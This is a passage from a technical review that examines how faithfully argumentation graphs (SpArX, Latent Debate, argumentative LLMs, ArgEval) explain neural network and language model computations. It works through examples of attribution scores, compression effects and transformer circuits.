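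Predictions therefore improved with almost no improvement in the match between internal parts. Kim and Lee also found that structural errors were concentrated in particular layers, which they connect with "dead" neurons, whose activation stays at or near 0 on all the data. A single total for the whole network doesn't show this, so someone deciding whether to trust one part of a graph would need the score for that layer.

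The distinction between outputs and internal parts applies only to methods that look inside the network. In *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method*, Vilone and Longo (2022) build argumentation frameworks with a method that works for any kind of model. No part of these frameworks is meant to match a neuron, so only prediction fidelity applies of the two measures.

### A perfect score for a wrong graph

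Because both unfaithfulness measures only compare activations on data, a graph can get a perfect score and still have an input's effect backwards.

Suppose two inputs, *x* and *y*, are equal in every example. One hidden neuron copies *x*, another copies *y*, and the output is twice the first minus the second. The two neurons always have the same activation, so SpArX merges them. The merged neuron receives *x* and *y* with a weight of 0.5 each, and its outgoing weight is 2 − 1 = 1. On every example, it has the same activation as the two it replaced and the output is unchanged, so both measures are exactly 0.

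If *y* rises by 1 and *x* stays fixed, the network's output falls by 1, while the graph's output rises by 0.5. The graph therefore wrongly shows *y* as a supporter of the output. It still satisfies monotonicity, because both of its inputs support the merged neuron, which supports the output.

Real datasets seldom contain two identical features, but they often contain strongly correlated ones, such as the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei in the breast cancer data. The local version of input-output unfaithfulness would detect the error in the example with *x* and *y*, because its random inputs vary the two separately. It would not detect errors about the effect of changing a hidden neuron, because it changes only the inputs.

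### Why a support edge does not make an input a supporter

Even a perfectly faithful graph can mislead a reader who follows its edges one at a time. In the "exclusive or" (XOR) network from the previous section, SpArX merges each pair of similar hidden neurons. With the weights rounded to simple values, the result is:

h₁ = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₀)

output = h₁ + h₂

As before, every edge is monotone, but raising x₀ can raise or lower the output, depending on x₁. Two paths lead from x₀ to the output, one through its support for h₁ and one through its attack on h₂, and x₁ determines which is active. So "x₀ supports h₁" and "h₁ supports the output" both describe the network correctly, but "x₀ supports the output" does not follow.

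Ayoobi and colleagues correctly say that the two-layer graph of their XOR network shows the rule the network has learned. For larger graphs, they also suggest an easier display, a word cloud that shows how the input features affect the output and leaves out the hidden arguments. One natural way to compute such a summary for XOR is to multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output and add the results. This gives 1 − 1 = 0 for both inputs, so they look irrelevant even though they fully determine the output.

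The number of paths grows quickly with depth. Ayoobi and colleagues measure how hard a graph is to understand by multiplying the numbers of merged neurons in its hidden layers. In a fully connected network, this is also the number of paths from any one input to any one output. The breast cancer graph at 80% compression has ten merged neurons in each of two layers, so 100 paths connect each input to each output. A reader who wants to know whether a feature counts for or against a diagnosis has to combine all 100.

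### Scoring arguments across many paths

Attribution functions do this combining automatically, by giving each argument a number for its influence on the topic. Three kinds are common:

- **Removal** scores are the topic's strength minus its strength without the argument.
- **Gradient** scores are the rate at which the topic's strength changes when the argument's base score changes slightly.
- **Shapley** scores, which come from game theory, are the average change in the topic's strength when the argument joins the others, over all the orders in which they could be added.

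They can disagree completely. Suppose x₀ is 0.9 and x₁ is 1 in the XOR network, so that the output is 0.1. Counting only the two inputs as removable gives:

| Score | x₀ | x₁ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Gradient | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

All these numbers are correct. Removing x₁ leaves an output of 0.9, so including it lowers the output by 0.8. But raising x₁ slightly widens the gap between the inputs and raises the output, so its gradient is positive. The Shapley score of x₀ is 0 because adding x₀ first raises the output by 0.9 and adding it second lowers the output by the same amount.

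Each kind of score satisfies a principle that the others can violate. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) proves this for scores that explain the difference between two topics, and the XOR example shows the same pattern for one topic. Removal scores satisfy counterfactuality, which requires that removing an argument with a positive score lowers the topic's strength and removing one with a negative score raises it. Gradient scores satisfy local faithfulness, which requires an argument's score to have the correct sign for small changes in that argument's base score. Shapley scores satisfy efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the topic's strength and its base score. With two topics, the sum needs a correction for their effects on each other.

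Using a different score would not solve the problem. In the XOR example, counterfactuality rules out a positive score for x₁ and local faithfulness rules out a negative one. They conflict because changing x₁ slightly and removing it have opposite effects in this network. Impossibility results for feature attribution place more general limits on such scores.

In *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023) prove several guarantees for gradient scores under the DF-QuAD semantics when an argument has only one path to the topic, including counterfactuality and a principle that arguments with larger scores have larger effects when removed. They call this principle monotonicity, although it has little to do with the axiom of that name. All these guarantees can fail when an argument has several paths to the topic. The researchers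 consider this desirable, because the balance and monotonicity axioms only constrain the effects of direct attackers and supporters, and a faithful score should reflect how the semantics behaves.

Their guarantees suit online debates better than neural networks. In one of their examples, people reply to a tweet about a hostage crisis, and each reply has exactly one path to the original tweet. In a fully connected network with several neurons per layer, only neurons in the last hidden layer have a single path to the output.

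One of the single-path guarantees is also too strong. Under it, removing an argument changes the topic's strength by exactly the argument's base score times its gradient. Suppose a topic with base score 0.2 has a supporter of 0.8 and an attacker of 0.4. DF-QuAD gives the topic a strength of 0.52, and the supporter's gradient is 0.8. Removing the supporter should then lower the topic's strength by 0.64, which is more than the full 0.52, but the strength falls by only 0.40. The guarantee fails because DF-QuAD has different slopes above and below the topic's base score, unless that score is 0.5. Every argument in the tweet example has a base score of 0.5, so the problem does not appear there.

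Scores for single arguments are also a poor guide to the effect of a group. In the XOR example, both inputs have negative removal scores, but removing them together lowers the output from 0.1 to 0, so the pair's score is positive. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example under the quadratic energy model. It defines a principle called consistency, under which the union of two sets with scores of the same sign must also have that sign, and shows that removal and Shapley scores both violate it. The only function in the paper that satisfies consistency scores a set by the largest gradient among its members. It satisfies the principle trivially, because the largest of several negative numbers is still negative. It gives the XOR inputs a score of +1, which doesn't measure their joint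 effect.

This matters for SpArX because each merged neuron represents a group. Two neurons that each lower the output when present might raise it together, and a single label on the merged argument would then be wrong for both.

### A network with a planted bias

Scores are easier to judge when the right answer is known in advance. Yin and colleagues created such a case by altering COMPAS data, which classifies defendants as low, medium or high risk. They relabelled about 70% of the African-American defendants in the low category as medium, and about 70% of those in the medium category as high. They then trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on the altered data and translated it into a QBAF without merging any neurons.

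For one African-American defendant, the network predicted medium risk, but changing only the person's race to Caucasian changed the prediction to low. Yet race's gradient score for the "medium" output was −0.0175, the closest to zero of the eight input features. Its score for the difference between the "medium" and "low" outputs was 0.276, the largest of the eight. Race barely affected the "medium" output but strongly lowered the "low" output, so it changed which was higher.

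The pattern held for 141 defendants whose prediction changed from medium to low in the same way. Race's average rank out of eight was 5.16 for the medium output and 2.62 for the contrast between medium and low. The defendants were chosen because race decided their prediction, so even the better ranking understated its importance. The improvement came from explaining why the network scored medium above low, instead of why it gave medium a high score. The argument graph contributed little, because it performs the same calculation as the network, and differentiating the network's outputs directly would have given the same scores.

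### Do the scores survive compression?

In practice, someone might compress a network with SpArX and then score the arguments in the smaller graph. This is only safe if the scores resemble those of the full network. In 2025, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, tested this on networks with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 100 logistic neurons. They computed gradient scores in the full graph, averaged them over each group of merged neurons, and compared the averages with the scores in the compressed graph:

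| Dataset | Rank correlation at 90% compression | Average shift in rank at 90% | Top ten kept at 10% | Top ten kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.86 | 16% | 63% | 75% |
| Diabetes | 0.82 | 31% | 87% | 49% |
| Breast cancer | 0.82 | 27% | 86% | 47% |
| COMPAS | 0.93 | 31% | 93% | 53% |

Peacock and colleagues conclude that compression preserves argument scores well. The correlations support this, but at 90% compression about half of the ten most influential arguments drop out of the top ten on three of the four datasets. Iris is the exception, probably because it has only four inputs, so a heavily compressed iris graph has few arguments. The breast cancer graphs keep all 30 inputs and have between 1 and 20 merged neurons at this level. Ranking their arguments at random would keep roughly 20% to 32% of the top ten, so the 47% they kept is better than chance, but not by much.

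The shifts in rank are harder to reconcile with the correlations. Shuffling a list at random moves each item by about a third of the list's length on average, so a shift of 31% is close to random. If no scores were tied, a shift that large would limit the rank correlation to about 0.42, far below the 0.93 reported for COMPAS. Tied scores might explain the discrepancy, because a ranking has to order them arbitrarily. Until someone checks this, the high correlations are weak evidence that a user would see the same arguments at the top.

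Scores can also apply to relations, the individual attacks and supports. Peacock and colleagues used Shapley scores for relations and found that compression preserved these less well. At 20% compression, only 25% to 31% of the ten most influential relations stayed in the top ten, depending on the dataset. The range was higher at 80% compression, from 28% to 62%, probably because a smaller graph has fewer relations that could fill the ten places. The average shift in rank was between 29% and 34% at every level of compression.

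This does not prove that compression damages relations more than arguments. Shapley scores take so long to compute that the researchers approximated them and used much smaller networks for the relations, with 2 to 10 neurons per layer. Errors in the approximation could reorder the relations even if compression had no effect.

A more basic problem is that both kinds of score ignore the weights on the edges. When SpArX merges four similar supporters, it compensates by adding up their outgoing weights. A score that ignores weights counts four supporters before the merger and one afterwards. It also treats a support with weight 12 the same as one with weight 0.1. The study therefore compares two unweighted graphs, neither of which computes what the network computes, and its results may reflect the choice of scores more than the faithfulness of SpArX.

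The study's last experiment did use the weights, and it changed the original network. Peacock and colleagues searched the compressed graph for edge weights that would give the topic a desired strength, then divided each new weight equally among the original edges it represented. With these weights in the full network's graph, the topic reached the desired strength in only 2% to 21% of cases, but it moved closer in 80% to 99%. Starting the search on the full graph from these weights, instead of from random ones, cut the average run-time by 43% to 87% at 90% compression for networks with at least 500 edges.

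The compressed graphs thus gave a useful direction for changing the full network, though seldom the right amount. Even the direction is uncertain evidence of faithfulness, because the experiment did not compare these changes with random ones. In Peacock and colleagues' example, the original weights lie between 6 and 13 and the new ones between 0 and 1. Weights that small pull a logistic neuron's output away from 0 and 1 whatever graph they come from, and this effect alone could bring many outputs closer to the desired strength.

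## Does an argument graph built from a language model track what the model computes?

Language models have too many neurons to explain by turning each one into an argument. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) instead treats each hidden state as an argument. A hidden state is the vector in the residual stream at one token position after one layer. For a model with 32 layers, this gives a graph of roughly 250 arguments.

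### From hidden states to arguments

The method explains a model's answers to true-or-false questions. The input is a claim followed by the phrase "The statement is True or False:". Chen and colleagues use only the claim's last token and the phrase's tokens, because the model has processed the whole claim by then. The graph has one argument for each of these tokens in every layer except the last.

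The method multiplies a hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which the model itself applies only after its last layer. The result shows how strongly the model would lean towards "True" or "False" if it stopped at that point, and is rescaled to a base score between −1 (False) and 1 (True). This score is probably least reliable in early layers, because training fits the matrix to the final states.

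They also scale each base score by the importance of its token. They use a separate language model to estimate how much deleting the token changes the meaning of the text. For example, "not" gets a high weight in "Tokyo is not in Japan", while "is" gets a low one.

Within a layer of the graph, each argument has an edge to the next one on its right. The last argument in each layer also has an edge to the last argument in the layer above. The topic argument is at the top right, and the sign of its strength is the graph's answer. An edge is a support if the two arguments it connects have the same sign, and an attack otherwise.

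These edges don't follow the transformer's connections. An attention head takes its input from the previous layer's output at earlier positions, so changing the state at position 3 after layer 10 cannot affect position 4 until layer 11. The graph instead has an edge between the two positions in layer 10, and no path from position 3 in layer 10 to position 4 in layer 11. If directionality is a claim about how the network responds to interventions, the network can violate it even though the graph's formula satisfies it.

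### A semantics with negative strengths

Chen and colleagues designed a new semantics because the usual scale from 0 to 1 does not suit arguments for "False". If 0.5 is neutral, arguments at 0.3 and 0.2 both lean towards "False", so support from the first should push the second closer to 0. DF-QuAD instead raises the second argument's score to 0.44.

In their semantics, *E* is the sum of the signed strengths of all the arguments with an edge to *a*, and β is the base score of *a*:

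σ(a) = tanh(E) + β(a) × (1 − tanh|E|)

Their worked example is a discussion about playing football:

| Argument | Base score | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| We should play football this afternoon (topic) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| We shouldn't, because it may rain | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| The forecast says it won't rain | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Playing will be fun | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The forecast attacks the objection about rain because their signs differ. For the objection, *E* is 0.1, so its strength is 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.90 = −0.35. For the topic, *E* is −0.35 + 0.6 = 0.25, so its strength is 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.62.

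Chen and colleagues prove that an argument's strength never falls when *E* rises. As long as no argument changes sign, this gives ordinary monotonicity if we measure how strong an argument is by its distance from 0. An attacker then moves its target towards 0, and a supporter moves it further away.

However, an argument's strength can change sign during the computation, and the edges change type with it. If the forecast has a base score of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the objection's strength becomes +0.19. "We shouldn't, because it may rain" now supports playing football, and the topic rises to 0.83. The topic would have a strength of 0.77 without the objection, so the refuted objection has made the proposal stronger. This is the reverse impact that Mossakowski and Neuhaus treated as optional. It may be reasonable for hidden states, which can shift from one answer to the other, but it is odd for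 a debate. A user who sees an attack edge also cannot assume that it will remain an attack when something upstream changes.

The calculation only adds up signed strengths and doesn't use the labels "attack" and "support", so deleting the labels would change neither the strengths nor the graph's answer. High agreement between the graph's answers and the model's is therefore not evidence that the labels are right.

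### How often the graph agrees with the model

Chen and colleagues tested prediction fidelity, which is how often a method gives the same answer as the model, on six datasets of 500 claims each. Three datasets cover common sense, companies and altered facts, and the other three are converted quiz questions. The table shows each method's average over the datasets. Majority vote, which counts how many hidden states lean each way, was the best of the simple baselines. The single late state is the base score of the top-right argument, without any debate.

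| Model | Latent Debate | Without token weights | Majority vote | Single late state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.4% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 96.6% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.4% |

The paper's main table gives slightly higher averages for Latent Debate (85.9%, 93.5% and 97.1%), but these do not match the results for the individual datasets.

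The full method beats majority voting on all three models, but the graph without token weights clearly beats it only on Llama-2-13B. On the other two models, the unweighted graph does no better than a vote, so the whole gain appears only when the token weights are added. Those weights come from a separate language model, so they contain no information about how the explained model works. A majority vote with the same weights would show whether the graph adds anything on these two models, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

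Another useful baseline would be a surrogate that always gives the same answer. On one set of quiz questions, five methods each matched 77.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. They may all have answered "True" to every question, or all "False", which would require no access to the model's hidden states.

The comparison with the single late state is harder to dismiss. The graph already uses that state as the topic's base score, yet on two of the three models the debate makes the prediction worse. The largest drop is for Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, where agreement falls from 88.2% to 74.0%.

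This could result from the formula. Suppose every base score is 0.3, which mildly favours "True" for every state. Strengths grow along the edges, and near the top of the graph *E* is about 1.7 for the last argument in each layer. Since tanh(1.7) is about 0.93, an argument's own base score is scaled down to about 7% of its value. Even if the topic's base score switched to −1, its strength would still be 0.87, so the graph's answer would remain "True". If a model changed its answer in a late layer, its earlier states could therefore keep the graph's answer from changing.

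Those earlier states are not independent evidence either, because each layer adds to the residual stream. The state after layer 20 already contains the state after layer 19, so treating them as two separate supporters counts the layer 19 state twice.

### Does the structure of the graph matter?

Chen and colleagues reply that a single hidden state is the wrong baseline because their goal is a structured surrogate, which should reflect the model's internal organisation and thinking steps as well as its outputs. They concede that the single state has better input-output faithfulness but say it is not structurally faithful.

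A single late state explains very little, because it shows what the model was about to answer, which is nearly the same as the answer. But adding parts to a graph does not make it structurally faithful. The base scores match the model's hidden states because the method reads them from those states, but the experiments do not compare the edges or the final strengths with anything inside the model.

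The comparison of graph layouts gives some indirect evidence that the graph does not work like the model. A more complex layout, which also connects states of the same token across layers, agreed with Llama-3.1-8B 79.4% of the time, with Mistral-7B 85.4% and with Llama-2-13B 79.6%. The simple layout did better by about 4, 7 and 17 percentage points, respectively. A transformer is densely connected, so if the graph worked like the model, one might expect the extra edges to help.

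The lower agreement could also come from the formula. The edges have no weights, so *E* grows with the number of edges. With 20 incoming arguments of strength 0.2, *E* is 4 and the base score counts for less than 0.1% of its value. The experiment therefore can't show whether agreement is lower because the graph misrepresents the model's structure or because the formula saturates. The simple layout is used because it predicts better and is easier to read, and neither is evidence that its edges exist in the model.

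Chen and colleagues state the limitation themselves. They describe their methods as diagnostic and "not meant to serve as definitive explanations of model reasoning".

### Detecting wrong answers

An argument graph can help diagnose a model's errors without faithfully explaining what the model computes. Chen and colleagues used their graphs to predict when a model's answer is false, which they call a hallucination. They divided each graph into lower, middle and upper layers, and for each part computed the number of attacks and the average and variance of both the base scores and the final strengths. They then trained a set of small decision trees on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

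They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The detector averaged 0.82 over the six datasets, against 0.79 for SAPLMA, a probe (a small classifier trained directly on hidden states). Another table in the paper gives the detector an average of 0.79, so the two methods are best treated as equal. The probe did better on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

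The detector has a clearer advantage on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. After training only on common-sense claims, it averaged 0.75 on the other five datasets, while the probe averaged 0.69. A plausible reason is that the detector uses only 15 numbers, whereas a probe uses thousands of activations and so can more easily fit patterns peculiar to its training data.

It is less clear that argumentation contributes to this. Chen and colleagues also tested each number on its own, which makes it possible to compare values from before and after the semantics is applied:

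| Average AUROC | Base scores (before) | Final strengths (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Variance | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The semantics slightly reduces the information in both cases. The number of attacks, the most direct measure of disagreement in the graph, scored 0.49. These averages understate how informative some of the measures are, because their relation to errors reverses on TruthfulQA. The average base score gets 0.34 there, which would be 0.66 if the detector used it in the opposite direction. The number of attacks scores between 0.40 and 0.53 on every dataset, so it is weak in either direction.

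SHAP, a feature-scoring method, ranked the variance of base scores in the middle layers as the detector's most important input. Disagreement among a model's middle layers therefore seems to be a warning sign. But measuring it does not require the graph's edges, and the paper does not report a detector that uses only the base scores. The analysis also does not show that disagreement causes errors, since a hard question could produce both.

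### When the graph makes the decision

Other systems compute their answer from the argument graph. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) prompt a language model to write one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, the model also writes one argument for and one against each of those. The model then gives every argument a confidence score, and DF-QuAD uses these as base scores to compute the claim's strength. The system answers "True" if the strength is above 0.5.

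The graph explains this decision faithfully in a way that Latent Debate's graph cannot, because no hidden process chooses between "True" and "False" after the scores are set. A proof that DF-QuAD is monotone is therefore also a proof about how the system decides. By contrast, a model that writes out its reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought) may reach its answer by a different process from the one it describes.

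Freedman and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on general, strategic and medical claims, half of them true. Averaging their results over all the models and datasets gives:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 66% |
| Model's confidence in the claim, without arguments | 66% |
| Chain-of-thought | 68% |
| Argument graph, claim's base score fixed at 0.5 | 60% |
| Argument graph, claim's base score set by the model | 66% |

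The argument-graph rows show the version with two arguments. The deeper version scored 62% and 65%. GPT-4o, a larger model, showed a similar pattern on the medical claims, scoring 85% when asked directly and at most 83% with an argument graph.

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably to chain-of-thought. This is fair for the versions in which the model sets the claim's base score, but those versions are no more accurate than the model's confidence alone. When the base score is neutral and the result depends only on the arguments, accuracy drops by about six points. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the base score, the only number in the graph that the arguments don't explain.

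### Contesting a decision

The main benefit of these systems is that people can correct them. In one example, the language model Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A user who noticed a fallacy in the argument lowered its score to 0.5, and the verdict changed to "True". If the claim has a base score of 0.5 and a supporting argument scored 0.7, for instance, this change raises the claim's DF-QuAD strength from 0.40 to 0.60.

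Freedman and colleagues define two properties that make such corrections predictable. They call an argument "pro" if its path to the claim contains an even number of attacks and "con" if the number is odd, so an argument that attacks an attacker of the claim is pro.

- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
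- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

DF-QuAD satisfies both, and the quadratic energy model satisfies stricter versions in which the strength has to change. These guarantees depend on the graph being a tree, where each argument has exactly one path to the claim. In the earlier example where strengthening an attacker helped the topic, the attacker had two paths to it. ArgRAG, a 2025 system by Zhu and colleagues, builds its arguments from retrieved documents and allows cycles, so the guarantees for trees don't automatically apply to it.

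A correction in either system affects only the case at hand, and the language model can make the same mistake in the next one. Dejl, Williams and Toni, in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, address this with ArgEval, a system they applied to treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds one general graph for each treatment. Every argument has a condition, such as "the patient is 65 or older". For each patient, the system removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet and applies DF-QuAD to the rest.

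Changing an argument's base score in the general graph affects every patient to whom that argument applies. Because the graphs are trees, monotonicity also determines the direction of the effect. If a doctor strengthens an argument against a treatment, that treatment's score cannot rise for any patient.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on nine treatments and 360 invented patients, with correct recommendations based on rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version matched 88.2% of these recommendations, compared with 86.3% for the same language model without arguments, but the worst version matched only 44%.

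They then corrected a middling version after looking at one patient, an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus. They adjusted the base scores for one type of radiotherapy and clarified that surgeons cannot safely remove a tumour from the thalamus. The match rate over all patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

This is a large gain from one case, but the test made it easier to achieve. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so the correction about surgery was relevant to 120 of them. The correction changed the instructions that the language model follows when it extracts facts about a patient. It changed no argument or base score, and no axiom covers extraction.

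The match rate is also lenient. A "recommended" treatment matches any score from 0.5 to 1, a "not recommended" one matches 0 to 0.5, and a "maybe" matches 0.25 to 0.75. If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that always returned 0.5 would match every label. This favours the versions that start each treatment at 0.5, because a treatment with no applicable arguments keeps that score. They matched more labels (69% to 88%) than the versions in which the model set the starting score (44% to 77%). Dejl and colleagues suggest another reason for this difference, that a treatment with a high starting score may still be wrong for a particular patient. A separate measure, which compares the ranking of the treatments and does not have the match rate's weakness, also improved after the correction, from 0.965 to 0.978.

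### Where the arguments and scores come from

None of these guarantees applies to the language model that supplies the arguments and scores. When Freedman and colleagues ask the model for a score, they give it both the argument and the claim it bears on. The model could first compute an answer about the claim, then give high scores to the arguments that agree with that answer. The graph would still correctly show how the scores led to the verdict, and every axiom would hold, but the real reason for the verdict would not be in the graph. Lowering one score would change the result in the expected direction without revealing why the model had given that score.

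The same gap exists in systems that learn their graphs from data. In *ProtoArgNet*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025) classify images by comparing them with typical parts, such as the beak or tail of a bird species. In one example, they painted a sparrow's tail black. The head then supported the correct species, while the tail attacked it. A small network combines these parts, and SpArX can translate this kind of network into a QBAF that represents it exactly, at least until SpArX merges units. But a much larger convolutional network computes how closely a patch of the image resembles a typical tail, and the graph does not explain that calculation.

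*Deep Arguing* gives neural networks an even larger role, using them to set every base score and edge weight in its graph. Training examples support others with the same label and attack those with different ones. A new image attacks the examples that are irrelevant to it, and the system chooses the class whose topic argument ends up strongest. The system is usually about as accurate as an ordinary network. It also handles datasets on which Gradual AA-CBR, an earlier system that learns graphs of examples in a similar way, ran out of time.

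Here the axioms describe the decision rule only if the strengths converge. Training discourages cycles but does not rule them out, so the system stops after a fixed number of updates, even if the strengths are still changing.

Even in a graph without cycles, the explanation begins after the networks have done most of the computation. For one photograph of a ship, the graph in *Deep Arguing* shows that the new image attacked all but one of the example trucks as irrelevant, which led to the image being classified as a ship. A reader can follow every step from those attacks to the classification. But the attacks come from comparing two lists of unnamed learned features, and the graph shows only the resulting weight.

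## How do transformer components combine evidence?

*Latent Debate* starts from a formula and applies it to a model's hidden states. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead start by measuring what individual heads, MLP layers and features do, usually on one narrow task, and then describe the mechanism they find. Their measurements can show whether "attack" and "support" accurately describe what components do, even though the researchers do not set out to test argumentation axioms.

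### Why direct contributions add up

Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix turns the final stream into logits. Each token's logit is a weighted sum of the stream's entries, with fixed weights. Applying those weights to each component's vector and adding the results therefore gives the same logit as applying them to the final stream.

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and the fixed numbers for "Italy" are 2 and −1. An attention head writes (1, 0.5) and an MLP layer writes (0.5, 2). Their direct contributions are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 − 2 = −1. The combined vector is (1.5, 2.5), which gives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, the sum of the two contributions. The final normalisation divides both contributions by the same number.

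This holds for every transformer, including one with random weights, so it is no more informative than additive monotonicity was in the graphs built with LRP. It also describes only a single completed run. If the head had written a different vector, a later MLP layer might have changed its output in response. Experiments are needed to test whether one component's contribution stays the same when another's changes.

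### Recalling a fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked for independent contributions in the language model Pythia-2.8b, using short prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They call a mechanism additive if several components independently raise the logit of the correct answer, these components do different things (so two copies of the same component do not count), and their sum favours the correct answer even if some of them would not do so alone.

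They found four kinds of contribution at the last token of the prompt:

- **Subject heads** attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** attend to "country" and raise many countries, whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** do both.
- **MLP layers** also raise many countries, without favouring the right one.

"Italy" gets the highest score because both the subject and the relation support it. To separate these two sources, Chughtai and colleagues split each head's contribution by the token it came from. They could do this because a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. They counted a head as a subject head if, on average, its contribution from the subject was more than ten times its contribution from the relation.

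The best evidence of independence is that subject heads raise attributes irrelevant to the question. One of them raises "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads similarly do not depend on the subject. When the researchers patched the main ones to test this, performance did not fall on average.

This fits well into an argument graph in which several weak supporters back one topic. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias of 1.5 favours "false". In the MLP-based semantics, the topic would have a base score of 0.18. Either supporter alone would raise its strength to 0.38, and both together would raise it to 0.62. If the model answers "true" only when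 the strength is above 0.5, it needs both supporters, even though the score is a simple sum.

The evidence comes from a small, handwritten dataset limited to prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions. Chughtai and colleagues also report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, which would make the contributions less independent.

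### Examples in the prompt as evidence

The text of a prompt can also act as evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured how prompt examples combine with steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They steered the model towards the same persona, or away from it when the vector's multiplier *m* was negative.

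With *N* examples in the prompt, they modelled the result as:

log-odds of an answer that matches the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here *b* is the starting point, and *a*, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. When α is between 0 and 1, each new example counts for less than the last. With the made-up values b = −4, a = 1, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering of size 1 |
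|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Steering adds 1 to the log-odds in every row, but it changes the probability by 24 percentage points in the middle row and by 5 or less in the others. This is why a small intervention can have a sudden, large effect on a model that is close to changing its answer.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering sizes they had left out when fitting its constants, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's measured probabilities. A high correlation is easier to reach when every curve rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1. But the formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become the more likely answer, with a correlation of 0.97.

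The formula closely resembles the MLP-based semantics. The starting point *b* corresponds to the base score, steering shifts it, and the examples act as supporters. However, their weights are not fixed. With the values above, the first example adds 0.8 to the log-odds and the 25th adds only 0.08. Monotonicity still holds because every example adds something. The decrease also makes sense if the examples are partly redundant, like reports that share a source.

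These experiments cannot show whether the model satisfies balance, because every example in the prompt matched the persona and only negative steering worked against it. The formula describes averages over many questions, and it fails when steering is very strong. Some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, showed no clear response to steering.

The formula describes the behaviour of a whole model. Many different arrangements of components could produce the same curve, so we can't infer that each example corresponds to a supporting component inside the model.

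Steering one belief can also change another. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards "sadness" changed its belief in "anger" too. A graph that treats the two beliefs as unconnected arguments would wrongly predict no change.

### Heads that lower the right answer

The clearest attackers found so far are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56.

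Three heads, which Wang and colleagues call Name Movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer) also attend to the name but lower its logit. To measure these direct effects, they replaced each head's direct output with its output on a sentence containing unrelated names. Mary's lead shrank when they did this to a Name Mover and grew when they did it to either of the other two heads.

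Wang and colleagues also simulated each head's output if it attended fully to a given name. In 98% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the two negative heads lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head. On these sentences, the negative heads are clearly attackers. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

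Whether a component counts as a supporter depends on the choice of topic argument. Wang and colleagues measured Mary's lead over John, so any component that raised both names equally had no effect on their results. Chughtai and colleagues point out that this leaves unexplained why the model predicts a name at all. A head that raises all names equally is a supporter if the topic is Mary's logit, but neutral if the topic is Mary's lead.

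The circuit also contains a kind of suppression that a QBAF cannot represent directly. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the 2022 circuit as a reference point, reasonably summarizes the effect of the S-Inhibition Heads as suppressing the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that these heads make the Name Movers attend less to "John", and therefore copy it less, rather than lowering John's logit directly.

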